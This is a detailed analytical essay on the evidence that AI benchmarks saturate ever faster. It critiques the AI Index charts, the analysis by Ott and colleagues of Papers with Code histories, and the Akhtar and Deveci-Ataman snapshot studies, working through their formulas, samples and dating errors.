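The SWE-bench row compares scores from two different tests. The 4.4% is from the full benchmark of 2,294 problems, and the 71.7% is from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that did not exist in 2023. Human reviewers checked the problems for this set and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair grading, which should make the remaining set easier, so some of the 67.3-point increase probably comes from the change of test.

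Even a clean first-year gain measures the points gained in a fixed time, not the time from release to saturation. GLUE's best score rose by 18.4 points in a little over a year, which took it past the human baseline. MMMU's rose by 18.8 points, which left it 4.4 points below even the lower baseline. The results differed because models started 17 points below people on GLUE and 23 points below them on MMMU.

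The 2025 edition also does not compare these gains with those on older benchmarks, which the claim of "faster than ever" requires. Scores on SuperGLUE rose 17.4 points in its first five months in 2019, so MMMU's gain of 18.8 points in about a year was not a record. GPQA Diamond's gain of 48.9 points is better evidence, since HellaSwag's best score had risen 38 points by 2020, the year after its release, but one benchmark is not enough to support a general claim.

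### How the wording changed from 2021 to 2026

The AI Index has for years described benchmark progress as fast, but it keeps changing the measure it uses. The 2021 edition warned that progress in language processing was beginning to outpace the tests, citing SuperGLUE as an example. The 2022 edition more cautiously reported that AI systems beat people on SuperGLUE and SQuAD by a few percent but had not yet mastered more complex language tasks.

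Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) shifted the emphasis to small gains. It called the yearly improvement on many benchmarks "marginal" and added that the speed at which benchmarks reach saturation "is increasing". The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in its summary of the report that the improvement was below 5% on all but seven of the benchmarks. Gains can be small while saturation speeds up, because scores near a ceiling have little room to rise. But small yearly gains are not evidence of faster saturation, because a benchmark that took ten years to reach its ceiling has the same small gains at the end as one that took two. An accompanying article, Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), drew the more modest conclusion that researchers should rethink their tests.

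The 2024 edition opens by stating that progress "accelerated in 2023". Its chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), lists ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE as saturated, describes harder tests such as SWE-bench and MMMU as welcome, and omits several of the previous year's benchmarks "due to saturation". The 2025 edition uses the phrase "faster than ever", and the 2026 edition uses "saturated in months". The wording has become stronger, but each claim rests on a different measurement: yearly gains in 2024, first-year gains in 2025, and shares of a human baseline in 2026.

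Stanford HAI also changed the set of benchmarks in 2026, keeping all eight from the 2025 chart and adding AIME, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. Adding new tests is sensible for a report on the current state of AI, but it makes the right-hand side of the chart steeper because scores on the added tests had recently climbed.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is missing from both charts. In VCR, a model answers a question about an image and picks the correct reason for its answer. Stanford HAI described it in 2025 as one of the few regularly featured benchmarks on which AI consistently fell short of people. A model first matched the human score of 85 in July 2024, 68 months after the first version of the VCR paper. On the charts, its line would have taken longer to reach the human baseline than the others that crossed it recently. The 2026 edition no longer has a section on VCR.

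Stanford HAI also dropped some benchmarks that models had not come close to solving. In the 2025 edition, the best score on the harder problems in BigCodeBench, a programming test, was 35.5%, against a human standard of 97%. The best score on VisualAgentBench, which tests agents in homes, games and apps, was 36.2%. Neither benchmark has a section in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI also dropped HumanEval and GSM8K, on which scores had reached 100% and 97.7%. There may be good reasons for each decision, but someone who relies only on the latest edition cannot track the unsolved benchmarks to saturation.

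### Testing the claim that tests are "saturated in months"

The 2026 edition supports this claim with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which models gained 30 points in a year. The best score was only 38.3%, so the benchmark was not saturated despite the rapid rise.

Benchmarks with a human baseline mostly took longer than the claim suggests. VCR took 68 months, and MATH took up to 46, from its release in March 2021 to a score of 97.9% in January 2025. MMMU took 17 or 24 months by the easier baseline. GPQA Diamond was the fastest of the four, at roughly a year. After 22 months, the best score on GAIA was 74.5%, still below the human score of 92%.

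MathArena takes its problems from new mathematics contests as they appear, so it has no fixed set of items whose lifetime one could measure. Its best score rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December, which appears to fit the claim better, but the two scores may not refer to the same problems.

The paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four, came out in June 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scores 89.3% in the 2026 AI Index, and the best score over the following year was 90.1%. If a plateau means a rise of less than one point in twelve months, MMLU-Pro reached one after six months. It could still distinguish between the best models, because first and fifth place were 2.6 points apart in early 2026, and with more than 12,000 questions, a gap above about 0.8 points is unlikely to be chance.

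Video-MMMU, which tests how much a model learns from educational videos, is the clearest case of a model passing the human baseline within months. The benchmark came out in January 2025 with a human baseline of 74.4%. Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so a model passed the baseline within ten months of release. Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 edition that no model had reached the baseline and that the best score was 66%, but the leaderboard it used listed none of the leading commercial models of 2025.

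## Benchmark histories extracted from Papers with Code

The *Dynabench* figure and its 2023 update cover twelve benchmarks between them, and the latest AI Index chart covers eleven. Ott and colleagues used all 3,765 image and language benchmarks they found on Papers with Code. This avoids one possible problem with the smaller charts, whose benchmarks may have been chosen for their steep curves. But about half of the 3,765 had scores from only one or two dates, and most lacked a reliable human baseline or a known ceiling.

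### How the site gathered results

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018 as a place to find machine learning papers that came with source code, DevClass reports. Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (February 2019) reported that the site had added more than 500 leaderboards. Most results from before 2019 must therefore have been added later, either from the old papers or by importing another collection. The site joined Facebook's AI division in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020).

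*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of the Papers with Code team, describes each result on the site as a record with four parts: task, dataset, metric and value. For example, the record for the model EfficientNet-B7 is image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844. Volunteers copied these records from papers by hand. The work was "laborious and error-prone", and people left out some results and misreported others.

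To help, the team wrote AxCell, a program that finds the results tables in a paper's source file, works out what each cell contains, matches the numbers to known leaderboards and keeps the best score for each. In a test on the site's own leaderboards, AxCell recovered 23% of the complete records, and only 37% of the records it produced were correct. The site therefore kept people in charge. A person selected a number in a table, and the software proposed the five most likely leaderboards. In tests on tables that people had already labeled, the right leaderboard was among the five for up to 85% of speech-recognition records and 97% of image-segmentation records.

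AxCell also keeps the scores of models that a paper introduces and discards those of models it only cites. Papers that introduce benchmarks usually test existing models on them, so AxCell would tend to skip the baseline scores from which Contextual AI starts counting. A volunteer could add these scores, but the first score on a leaderboard may come from a paper published months after the benchmark.

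### From leaderboards to a curated sample

*A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the extensive cleaning that the raw Papers with Code data needed before anyone could compare benchmarks. An ontology here is a database with a fixed vocabulary and a hierarchy of concepts. Volunteers had typed metric names in more than 800 ways, with over 60 variants for some metrics. Two experts spent several months merging the names and sorting the tasks under 16 broad headings. By August 2021 the database held 26,495 results from 7,649 papers.

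Ott and colleagues, from the same research group in Vienna, used a later version of this database. They also had to establish whether a higher value of each metric meant a better or worse result, since a mistake would make a benchmark's progress look like decline. The site's data was contradictory for 87 metrics, and the researchers settled these cases by hand.

Their study exists in two quite different versions. The first preprint, from March 2022, used data that the group had downloaded in June 2021. The published article, from November 2022, used a download from July 30, 2022. (One sentence in its methods section still gives mid-2021 as the end of the data, apparently a leftover from the preprint.)

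| | First preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 1,688 | 3,765 |
| Tasks | 406 | 947 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 1,111 (66%) | 1,935 (51%) |
| Curves sorted by shape | 115 | 1,079 |
| Steady growth | 23 (20%) | 460 (43%) |
| Saturation or stagnation | 81 (70%) | 378 (35%) |
| Late burst | 11 (10%) | 241 (22%) |

The sample more than doubled between the versions, growing by 2,077 benchmarks to 3,765, but the number with results at three or more dates rose by only 824. One or two dates are too few to show a meaningful curve, so about half of the 3,765 benchmarks cannot be used to study the time to saturation.

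### Progress measured against the last record

Contextual AI compared every score with a human baseline. That was impossible for thousands of benchmarks, so Ott and colleagues took both ends of the scale from each benchmark's own history. They define the relative improvement of the *i*-th record as

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*).

*R*ᵢ is the new best score and *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one. *A*, the anchor, is the first score on the leaderboard, and *M*, the maximum, is the last record.

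Their worked example is VQA v1 test-dev, a set of questions about images. The scores below come from *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on VQA v1 test-dev* on Papers With Code 2, a community rebuild of the original site. *M* − *A* is 64.5 − 58.6, or 5.9 points.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calculation | *r* | Range covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | NMN+LSTM+FT | 58.6% | Anchor | | 0% |
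| March 2016 | DMN+ | 60.3% | 1.7 / 5.9 | 0.29 | 29% |
| May 2016 | HieCoAtt | 61.8% | 1.5 / 5.9 | 0.25 | 54% |
| June 2016 | MCB | 64.2% | 2.4 / 5.9 | 0.41 | 95% |
| November 2016 | DAN | 64.3% | 0.1 / 5.9 | 0.02 | 97% |
| April 2017 | SAAA | 64.5% | 0.2 / 5.9 | 0.03 | 100% |

(Ott and colleagues count five models, starting in October 2015, so their fractions differ a little from these. The rebuilt leaderboard also has a seventh entry, with 63.3%, which was never a record because MCB had beaten it six days earlier.)

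The steps on any benchmark add up to 1, because the intermediate scores cancel when one adds the differences between successive records, leaving (*M* − *A*) / (*M* − *A*). This is true whether the last model answered nearly every question correctly or got a third of them wrong. Each curve therefore ends at its own ceiling, and its endpoint doesn't show whether researchers solved the benchmark or abandoned it.

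Scores on VQA v1 rise steeply for seven months and then almost stop improving, with a best score of 64.5%. The best score on its successor, VQA v2, is 82.3%, first reached in May 2022, according to Papers With Code 2's *Visual Question Answering on VQA v2 test-dev*. The tests differ, so 82.3% is not the ceiling of v1, but it suggests that progress on v1 stopped at 64.5% because researchers moved to the new version. With 82.3% as the maximum, the June 2016 record would have covered 24% of the range instead of 95%.

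Another problem with *r* is that its size depends on how often people report results. A benchmark with three successive records has two steps that average 0.5, while one with 21 records has steps that average 0.05, even if the total gain is the same. Ott and colleagues noticed a slight cluster of large improvements in language tasks around 2018 and 2019, and suggested that AI language ability may have jumped then. The timing fits the arrival of BERT, but it also fits a period when many language benchmarks were new and had few entries.

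### Three shapes without a time scale

Ott and colleagues grouped the curves with a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar items close together. Scores rise steadily in the largest of the three resulting clusters, which has 460 curves. In the second, with 378 curves, scores come close to their maximum early and gain little afterwards, a pattern the researchers call saturation or stagnation. The remaining 241 curves stay low for a long time and then jump.

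The second cluster is the main quantitative support for the article's conclusion that many benchmarks saturate "quickly". However, before comparing the curves, the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 and stretched or squeezed it to 1,200 time steps. After this rescaling, a benchmark whose scores cover 95% of their range in the first two months of a 20-month history can have the same curve as one whose scores do so in the first year of a ten-year history. "Quickly" therefore means early in a benchmark's recorded history, and the clusters don't show how many months saturation took.

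They are also a poor indication of whether systems have reached human-level performance. The curve for ImageNet, the article's example of steady growth, kept rising after systems passed the usual human baseline in 2015.

The analysis includes only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This filter is sensible, since a shape drawn through three points means little, but it leaves only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks (17%). There are more curves than benchmarks because some benchmarks have several metrics. The filter also removes the cases that would best support the claim that benchmarks are saturating ever faster. If two models close the whole gap within six months and no one submits another score, the benchmark has too few entries and too short a history to qualify.

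The curves may also leave out the years after the last record, since the article describes them as trajectories of best scores. In that case, a benchmark whose best score rose evenly for three years and then stayed flat for five would count as steady growth. The 378 may therefore miss some saturated benchmarks while including neglected ones such as VQA v1.

The share of curves in the saturation cluster fell from 70% in the preprint to 35% in the published version, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how common saturation is. Some of the drop probably comes from a change in scaling. In the preprint, Ott and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the highest score, much as Stanford HAI expresses scores as a percentage of a human baseline. On that scale VQA v1 starts at 91% and looks nearly saturated from the start, whereas in the published version it starts at 0. The published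 version also covered all metrics, while the preprint used only a sample of accuracy scores. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The wording of the conclusion changed along with the numbers, from "the majority of benchmarks" quickly approaching stagnation or saturation in the preprint to "a significant fraction" in the published article. Both versions describe the effect as "especially marked in the recent past".

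### What supports "especially marked in the recent past"

This part of the study bears most directly on whether intervals have shortened, but it has the least supporting evidence. Ott and colleagues do not report a release-to-saturation interval for any benchmark, compare older and newer benchmarks at the same age, or fit a trend by year of release. The clusters cannot provide this information because the rescaling removed the time scale.

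The nearest thing to evidence is a yearly life-cycle map, which plots the number of benchmarks in each of four states for each task. A benchmark is new in the year of its first result and disbanded from the year after its last result. Otherwise it is established, and the map separates established benchmarks with at least one new record that year from those with no new record or no results.

For language tasks, the map shows few benchmarks before 2015, a rapid increase from 2015 to 2018, and many more new ones in 2018 and 2019. Researchers created fewer in 2020. From 2019 on, many benchmarks had no new records.

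A boom in new benchmarks should later increase the number that go idle, even if each lasts as long as before. For example, if every benchmark gets new records for exactly three years, and researchers publish 20 benchmarks in 2013 and 200 in 2016, then 20 go idle in 2016 and 200 in 2019.

The map also assigns the same state to benchmarks where people keep failing to beat the record and benchmarks where nobody submits results any more. Only the first group offers any evidence of saturation, and the map does not show how large that group is.

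The researchers call a benchmark disbanded when their download contains no later results, so one that people used in autumn 2021 and again in autumn 2022, after the download, would wrongly count as disbanded. They acknowledge that this cutoff probably explains part of the 2021 peak in disbanded benchmarks.

The study does little to establish the statement about the recent past, though the statement could still be true. Nor is the study fully independent of the *Dynabench* paper. Ott and colleagues cite Kiela and colleagues in their introduction for the claim that many new language benchmarks had recently saturated fast, and the preprint presents its own result as "further confirmation" of the earlier finding. They also state that their analyses are mainly about how researchers use benchmarks, rather than about gains in what AI can do. The study is quite informative about that use, showing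 that many benchmarks are never used and that scores on others can jump after years of little movement.

### Missing results and the dates they move

Ott and colleagues published the dated records for each benchmark, the cluster of each curve, their corrections to the metrics, and the code. Readers can use these files to compute the time from release to saturation by choosing a threshold, such as 90% of the distance from the anchor to the maximum, finding the date of the first score above it, and subtracting the benchmark's release date.

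A benchmark should count as saturated only if people kept submitting results for perhaps two years without raising the record much. Checking this requires the full database, because the files of records leave out results that did not set a record. One could then compare benchmarks by year of release, using statistical methods that can handle the many benchmarks that are not yet saturated.

The reliability of the result depends on how complete Papers with Code was. Ott and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen datasets, ten for language and ten for images, which 7,595 papers had introduced or cited. They read a random sample of 365 of these papers and found that 14 (3.8%) had reported a new best score. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would have reported one. Papers with Code included record results from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate.

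The estimate is rough because it rests on 14 papers. A 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, which puts the site's coverage anywhere between 20% and 54%. (The article's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the 14 include papers that the site already had. If they do not, the best estimate is closer to a quarter.)

Ott and colleagues consider a third enough for aggregate analyses. That seems fair for a count of active benchmarks, but intervals are less reliable because each depends on two dates, and a single missing paper can change either one. VQA v1 again gives a sense of how far an interval can shift. The interval below ends when the best score has covered 90% of the range.

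| Version of the VQA v1 record | Interval |
|---|---|
| All six successive records | 7 months |
| First score missing | 3 months |
| June 2016 record missing | 12 months |
| Clock starts with the benchmark's paper (May 2015) | 13 months |
| Ceiling assumed to be 82.3% | Unfinished after 17 months |

Without the first score, the interval starts in March 2016 and the range to cover shrinks to 4.2 points. Without the June 2016 record, the best score doesn't cross the threshold until November. Either record could plausibly have been missing, since the site lacked most records. The first omission would shorten the interval by several months and the second would lengthen it by several months, which is a large error for benchmarks that supposedly saturate within a year or two.

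Blagec and colleagues explain that the database dates results by publication date, so a volunteer who entered a 2014 paper in 2019 did not shift the result by five years. Late entry is a bigger problem when a researcher downloads the data before anyone has entered the paper, because the result is then missing.

Gaps of this kind may not be equally common for benchmarks of all ages, which would make them matter more to a trend. Ott and colleagues note that an earlier analysis found some bias toward recent work on the site. If old benchmarks lack their first scores, their measured intervals are too short, which would partly hide any real shortening since then. If they lack the records that crossed the threshold, their measured intervals are too long, and the shortening would look bigger than it was. The coverage test does not separate old papers from new ones, so the direction of the error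 is unknown.

### Two studies of who uses benchmarks

In the earlier analysis, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they took about 4,000 widely cited datasets and 40,000 papers from Papers with Code and divided the papers into 137 communities, each working on one task. Research within these communities was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and many of the most used ones came from a few elite institutions.

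Koch and colleagues did not measure time to saturation, but their result matters for interpreting plateaus in benchmark scores. If most researchers in a field move to the same few datasets, best scores on the others will stop rising even if models could do better on them. Ott and colleagues also found that use was concentrated in a few datasets. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of image datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. Language was a partial exception to the pattern that Koch and colleagues found, with more new datasets made for particular tasks, so researchers may have concentrated less on a few datasets in the field that supplies most examples of rapid saturation.

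*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) links about 2,000 Papers with Code results on 25 popular benchmarks to the researchers and institutions that produced them. Communities that spanned several institutions and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the best score. This suggests that how quickly scores on a benchmark improve depends partly on who works on it and for how long. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results do not extend beyond the 25 benchmarks, which they chose for their popularity. They do not report the time from release to saturation.

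### The 2025 shutdown and a possible repeat

Meta shut down Papers with Code without notice on July 24 or 25, 2025, when it had 9,327 leaderboards, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on CodeSOTA, a self-described replacement. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coursera describes Hugging Face as the official successor, though one that replaces only some of what Papers with Code did.

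The leaderboard results are still available in the evaluation tables of Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, in files from the end of July 2025. The Vienna group had also deposited its curated 2022 database in a public repository. A researcher can therefore rerun the 2022 analysis and extend it by three years, although extending it would again require sorting new tasks and reconciling inconsistent metric names.

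The extra years would let someone check what happened between July 2022 and July 2025 to the 378 curves that Ott and colleagues put in the saturation cluster. Benchmarks whose records rose substantially in that period had only stagnated. Benchmarks where people kept submitting results without beating the record are better candidates for saturation, and their dates could go into a comparison by release year. Benchmarks with no new results would have to stay in the unfinished group.

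Neither the archive nor the copy on GitHub contains results published after July 2025, according to Coursera. Community rebuilds such as Papers With Code 2 accept new submissions, but a leaderboard continued on a rebuild may be missing results from the period when its curve appears to flatten.

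## Snapshot studies of language-model benchmarks, 2025–2026

A snapshot study can include benchmarks that are a few months old because it needs only the scores on one date, not the years of dated scores needed for histories like those Ott and colleagues extracted from Papers with Code. Two such studies cover the language-model benchmarks of the mid-2020s. Deveci and Ataman used scores published up to August 2025 to check whether any model had reached 80% on each of 52 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues, in a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, measured how tightly the top five scores cluster on each of 60 benchmarks. Both studies describe saturation as quick, but neither records when a benchmark became saturated.

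### Sixty benchmarks from developers' reports

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, had a clear scoring procedure and had an up-to-date leaderboard with several models. They also searched for highly cited papers and found only two benchmarks that the reports did not mention. They then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests and tests that build their questions from templates.

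The final list of benchmarks runs from LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage, to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a recent test of AI agents working in a command line. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's release date, number of items, top five scores and other properties, and a colleague reviewed each entry.

Release dates are not always clear. The ARC-AGI entry cites both the original puzzles from 2019 and a new version from 2025, and the entry for the WMT translation contests cites three different years. MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, has the full benchmark's release date, March 2021, but Deveci and Ataman list it under 2024.

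### From five scores to one index

The saturation index starts from the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* instead:

SE = √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* )

They then express the gap between first and fifth place in standard errors and convert it to a number between 0 and 1:

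*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = exp(−*R*²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows. The paper calls values from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" saturation and values of 0.9 or more "very high". An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

On MATH-500, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 was fifth with 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.0079 + 0.0177) / 22.4) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Dividing the one-point gap by this error gives an *R* of 0.30 and an index of exp(−0.087) = 0.92, which indicates very high saturation.

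Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. The gap between first and fifth place was 11.4 points and the standard error was 9.3 points. Their ratio, *R*, is 1.23, so the index is exp(−1.52) = 0.22, which falls in the "low" bin.

The paper also has a yes-or-no test, which counts the top models as statistically similar if the gap is below 1.96 standard errors. By that test even the leading models on Humanity's Last Exam are similar, although Akhtar and colleagues write that the benchmark retains "strong discriminative power". This happens because the square root treats a test of 2,500 questions as if it had only 50. With the usual formula, the 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models is almost nine standard errors, so the first is clearly better.

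Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that the index would not depend too strongly on test size. Their general formula uses *n*^α, where α ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5. The table gives the paper's index for five benchmarks, along with the formula's results at α = 0 and α = 1. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, and TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

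| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index, α = 0 | Index, α = 0.5 (paper) | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

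The order is the same in all three columns, but the values are very different. At α = 0, all five benchmarks look almost completely saturated. At α = 1, LiveBench barely reaches the "high" bin, and the other four are far below it. When Akhtar and colleagues varied α and the number of top models across their whole sample, the ranking was similarly stable, but some benchmarks moved to a different bin, usually a neighboring one. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster. The number of benchmarks it labels as saturated is much less reliable, because it depends on a choice of α that has no strong statistical justification.

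### Clustered scores below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated only if its best score is near the ceiling, but the index does not check this. They use the best observed score in place of the unknown ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition.

LiveBench, for example, has the highest index of the five in the table, 0.99, yet the top models scored only about 79% on it. The paper suggests that LiveBench has stagnated.

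Benchmark scores can start rising again after they stagnate. In the slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with colored grids, where models clustered below the ceiling until new kinds of models scored higher. GPQA Diamond may be another example. In the team's data, its top five scores ran from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.80 with the 564 questions that the paper lists. (The Diamond subset has 198 questions, which would raise the index to 0.88.) The 2026 AI Index lists a best score of 93.0%, so scores rose another five points after the benchmark would have qualified as highly saturated.

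A low best score doesn't always mean stagnation, however. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that some tasks have a ceiling well below 100% because the right answer depends on taste or on information missing from the question. He applied the saturation index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation. Natural Questions (real search queries) and QuAC (questions asked in a conversation) did too. These benchmarks may really be saturated if Majumdar is right about the tasks, but otherwise they have only stagnated, and the index doesn't distinguish the two cases.

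### Nearly half are saturated, at almost any age

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including 14 with very high saturation. They also compared benchmarks of different ages.

| Age | Benchmarks | High or very high saturation | Share | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 months | 21 | 9 | 42.9% | 0.51 |
| 24 to 60 months | 17 | 8 | 47% | 0.52 |
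| Over 60 months | 22 | 12 | 54.5% | 0.60 |

The paper gives the shares for the youngest and oldest groups but no counts. The counts in the table are those that fit these shares, the total of 29, and the release dates of the listed benchmarks.

According to the abstract, saturation rates increase with age, but the difference between the youngest and oldest groups is not statistically significant, as the paper notes. In the youngest group, 9 of 21 benchmarks were saturated, compared with 12 of 22 in the oldest. If age had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.55).

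Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the index from age, test size and other benchmark properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the test-size effect is built into the index's formula. If one test has 16 times as many questions as another, its standard error is half as large, so the same scores give it a lower index. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, which is suspiciously high given its many predictors and only 60 benchmarks.

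Age also complicates some of the comparisons between types of benchmark. Multilingual tests were less often saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, so a shift toward them could lengthen the time to saturation. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, though this comparison included just eight private benchmarks in one version of the paper and four in another.

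### What the age groups imply about intervals

A snapshot gives only an upper or a lower limit on each benchmark's time to saturation. MATH-500 became saturated sometime in the nearly five years between March 2021 and the snapshot, but the data don't show when. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was still unsaturated after roughly a year. Averaging these limits would not give a typical time to saturation.

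The shares by age are more useful, because they allow a rough test of whether intervals have stayed the same. Suppose that every benchmark has the same chance of becoming saturated each year, whenever it came out, and that it then stays saturated. The share saturated after *t* months is

1 − exp(−λ*t*),

where λ is the constant monthly rate. Most benchmarks in the oldest group came out in 2018 or 2019, and their median age at the start of 2026 was about 80 months. A share of 54.5% after 80 months means that λ is 0.0099, or a chance of about 11% per year. After 12 months, then, about 11% of benchmarks should be saturated. In the youngest group, that would be two or three of the 21 benchmarks instead of nine.

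Akhtar and colleagues do not make this calculation, and its result depends on the assumed ages. The median age in the youngest group is closer to 15 months, for which the formula gives an expected share of 14%. Even if all 21 benchmarks were 24 months old, the expected share would be only 21%.

The groups are small, so the shares are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 22 is 35% to 73%, which implies an expected share of 6% to 18% at 12 months if the yearly chance is constant. The interval for 9 out of 21 is 24% to 63%. The expected range doesn't overlap this interval at 12 or 15 months, but begins to at 18. A constant yearly chance therefore fits the data badly, but can't be ruled out. There are at least three possible reasons for the poor fit.

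The obvious explanation is that new benchmarks saturate faster. If the youngest group is typical of new tests in their first year, the yearly chance of saturation has risen from about 11% to 43%. But a general acceleration of AI would also have affected the older tests. Three years at 43% would alone leave only 19% of benchmarks unsaturated, whereas 10 of the 22 oldest (45%) remain unsaturated. Faster saturation can explain both groups only if new tests are inherently easier to saturate, or if the old tests that survived until the 2020s were unusually hard.

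Another possibility is that many new benchmarks have clustered scores without being saturated. LiveBench, at 79%, is in the youngest group. Short tests are especially prone to clustering. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, which the formula treats as about five and a half. If the best model solved 29 and the fifth-best 27, the index would be 0.82. Such clusters can form within months and break up when a better model appears, as happened with ARC-AGI. A benchmark's index can therefore be high at first and low later, which contradicts the assumption that a saturated benchmark stays saturated.

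The sample may also be missing old benchmarks that models solved long ago. To qualify through developers' reports, a benchmark had to appear in at least five published since 2022, and Deveci and Ataman observed that companies tend to drop a test once their models do well on it. Tests that models had mastered by 2021 were therefore less likely to get in than old tests that still separated models, although GLUE is on the list. This would make the saturated share of the oldest group too low. Such omissions alone would raise the expected share to 24%, the low end of the range for the youngest group, only if the sample were missing 23 to 43 old, saturated benchmarks, depending on whether the young ones are 15 or 12 months old. That is a lot for a sample of 60, but researchers published far more language benchmarks before 2021 than the 22 in the oldest group.

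Old leaderboards can cause a similar error. If developers no longer run a test, its top five may include outdated models with widely spread scores, and the test will look unsaturated even though current models would all score near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues name the quality of leaderboard data as a key limitation for future monitoring with their index.

### The 80% threshold and the age of unsolved tests

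Deveci and Ataman's sample of 52 benchmarks includes tests with images and video, which Akhtar and colleagues excluded. On 25 of the 52, no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached 80%.

Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 60% came out in 2025 and 32% in 2024. The other two, ActivityNet (2015) and EgoSchema (2023), test video understanding. Deveci and Ataman call this distribution "striking" and read it as a sign of rapid saturation. According to the release years in their appendix, models had surpassed 24 of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025, or 71%, so the reason they give for this reading, that models had surpassed "nearly all" of them, is an overstatement.

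Unsolved benchmarks would be concentrated in recent years even if benchmarks had always lasted equally long. Researchers keep releasing new ones and models need some time to solve them, so most of those still unsolved at any given time will be recent.

A constant 43% yearly chance of saturation reproduces the study's counts almost exactly. The calculation below assumes that the data end in late August 2025 and that benchmarks are released evenly through each year, so the average age is four months for benchmarks from 2025 and 14 months for those from 2024.

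| Release year | Benchmarks | Passed 80% | Expected at a constant 43% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | about 3 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | about 8 |
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 15 to 16 |

The close match doesn't prove that the chance was constant, because 43% is the value that fits best. The counts could look much the same if models had progressed slowly for years and then passed many tests of all ages during 2024 and 2025. The study does not give the date on which each benchmark first reached 80%, which is needed to tell these cases apart.

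Deveci and Ataman thought it highly plausible that models would surpass many of the 25 unsolved benchmarks within one or two years. SWE-bench Verified was one of the early ones to be surpassed, in November 2025. If models surpassed a constant 43% of the remaining benchmarks each year, they would surpass about 11 in the first year and 17 within two, so even if the forecast comes true in full, it will not be evidence of acceleration.

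The release years are also imprecise. Deveci and Ataman list MMMU under 2024, although it came out in November 2023, and LiveCodeBench under 2025, although the paper they cite for it is from 2024. Dates that are too late make unsolved benchmarks look newer than they are and would shorten any interval calculated from them.

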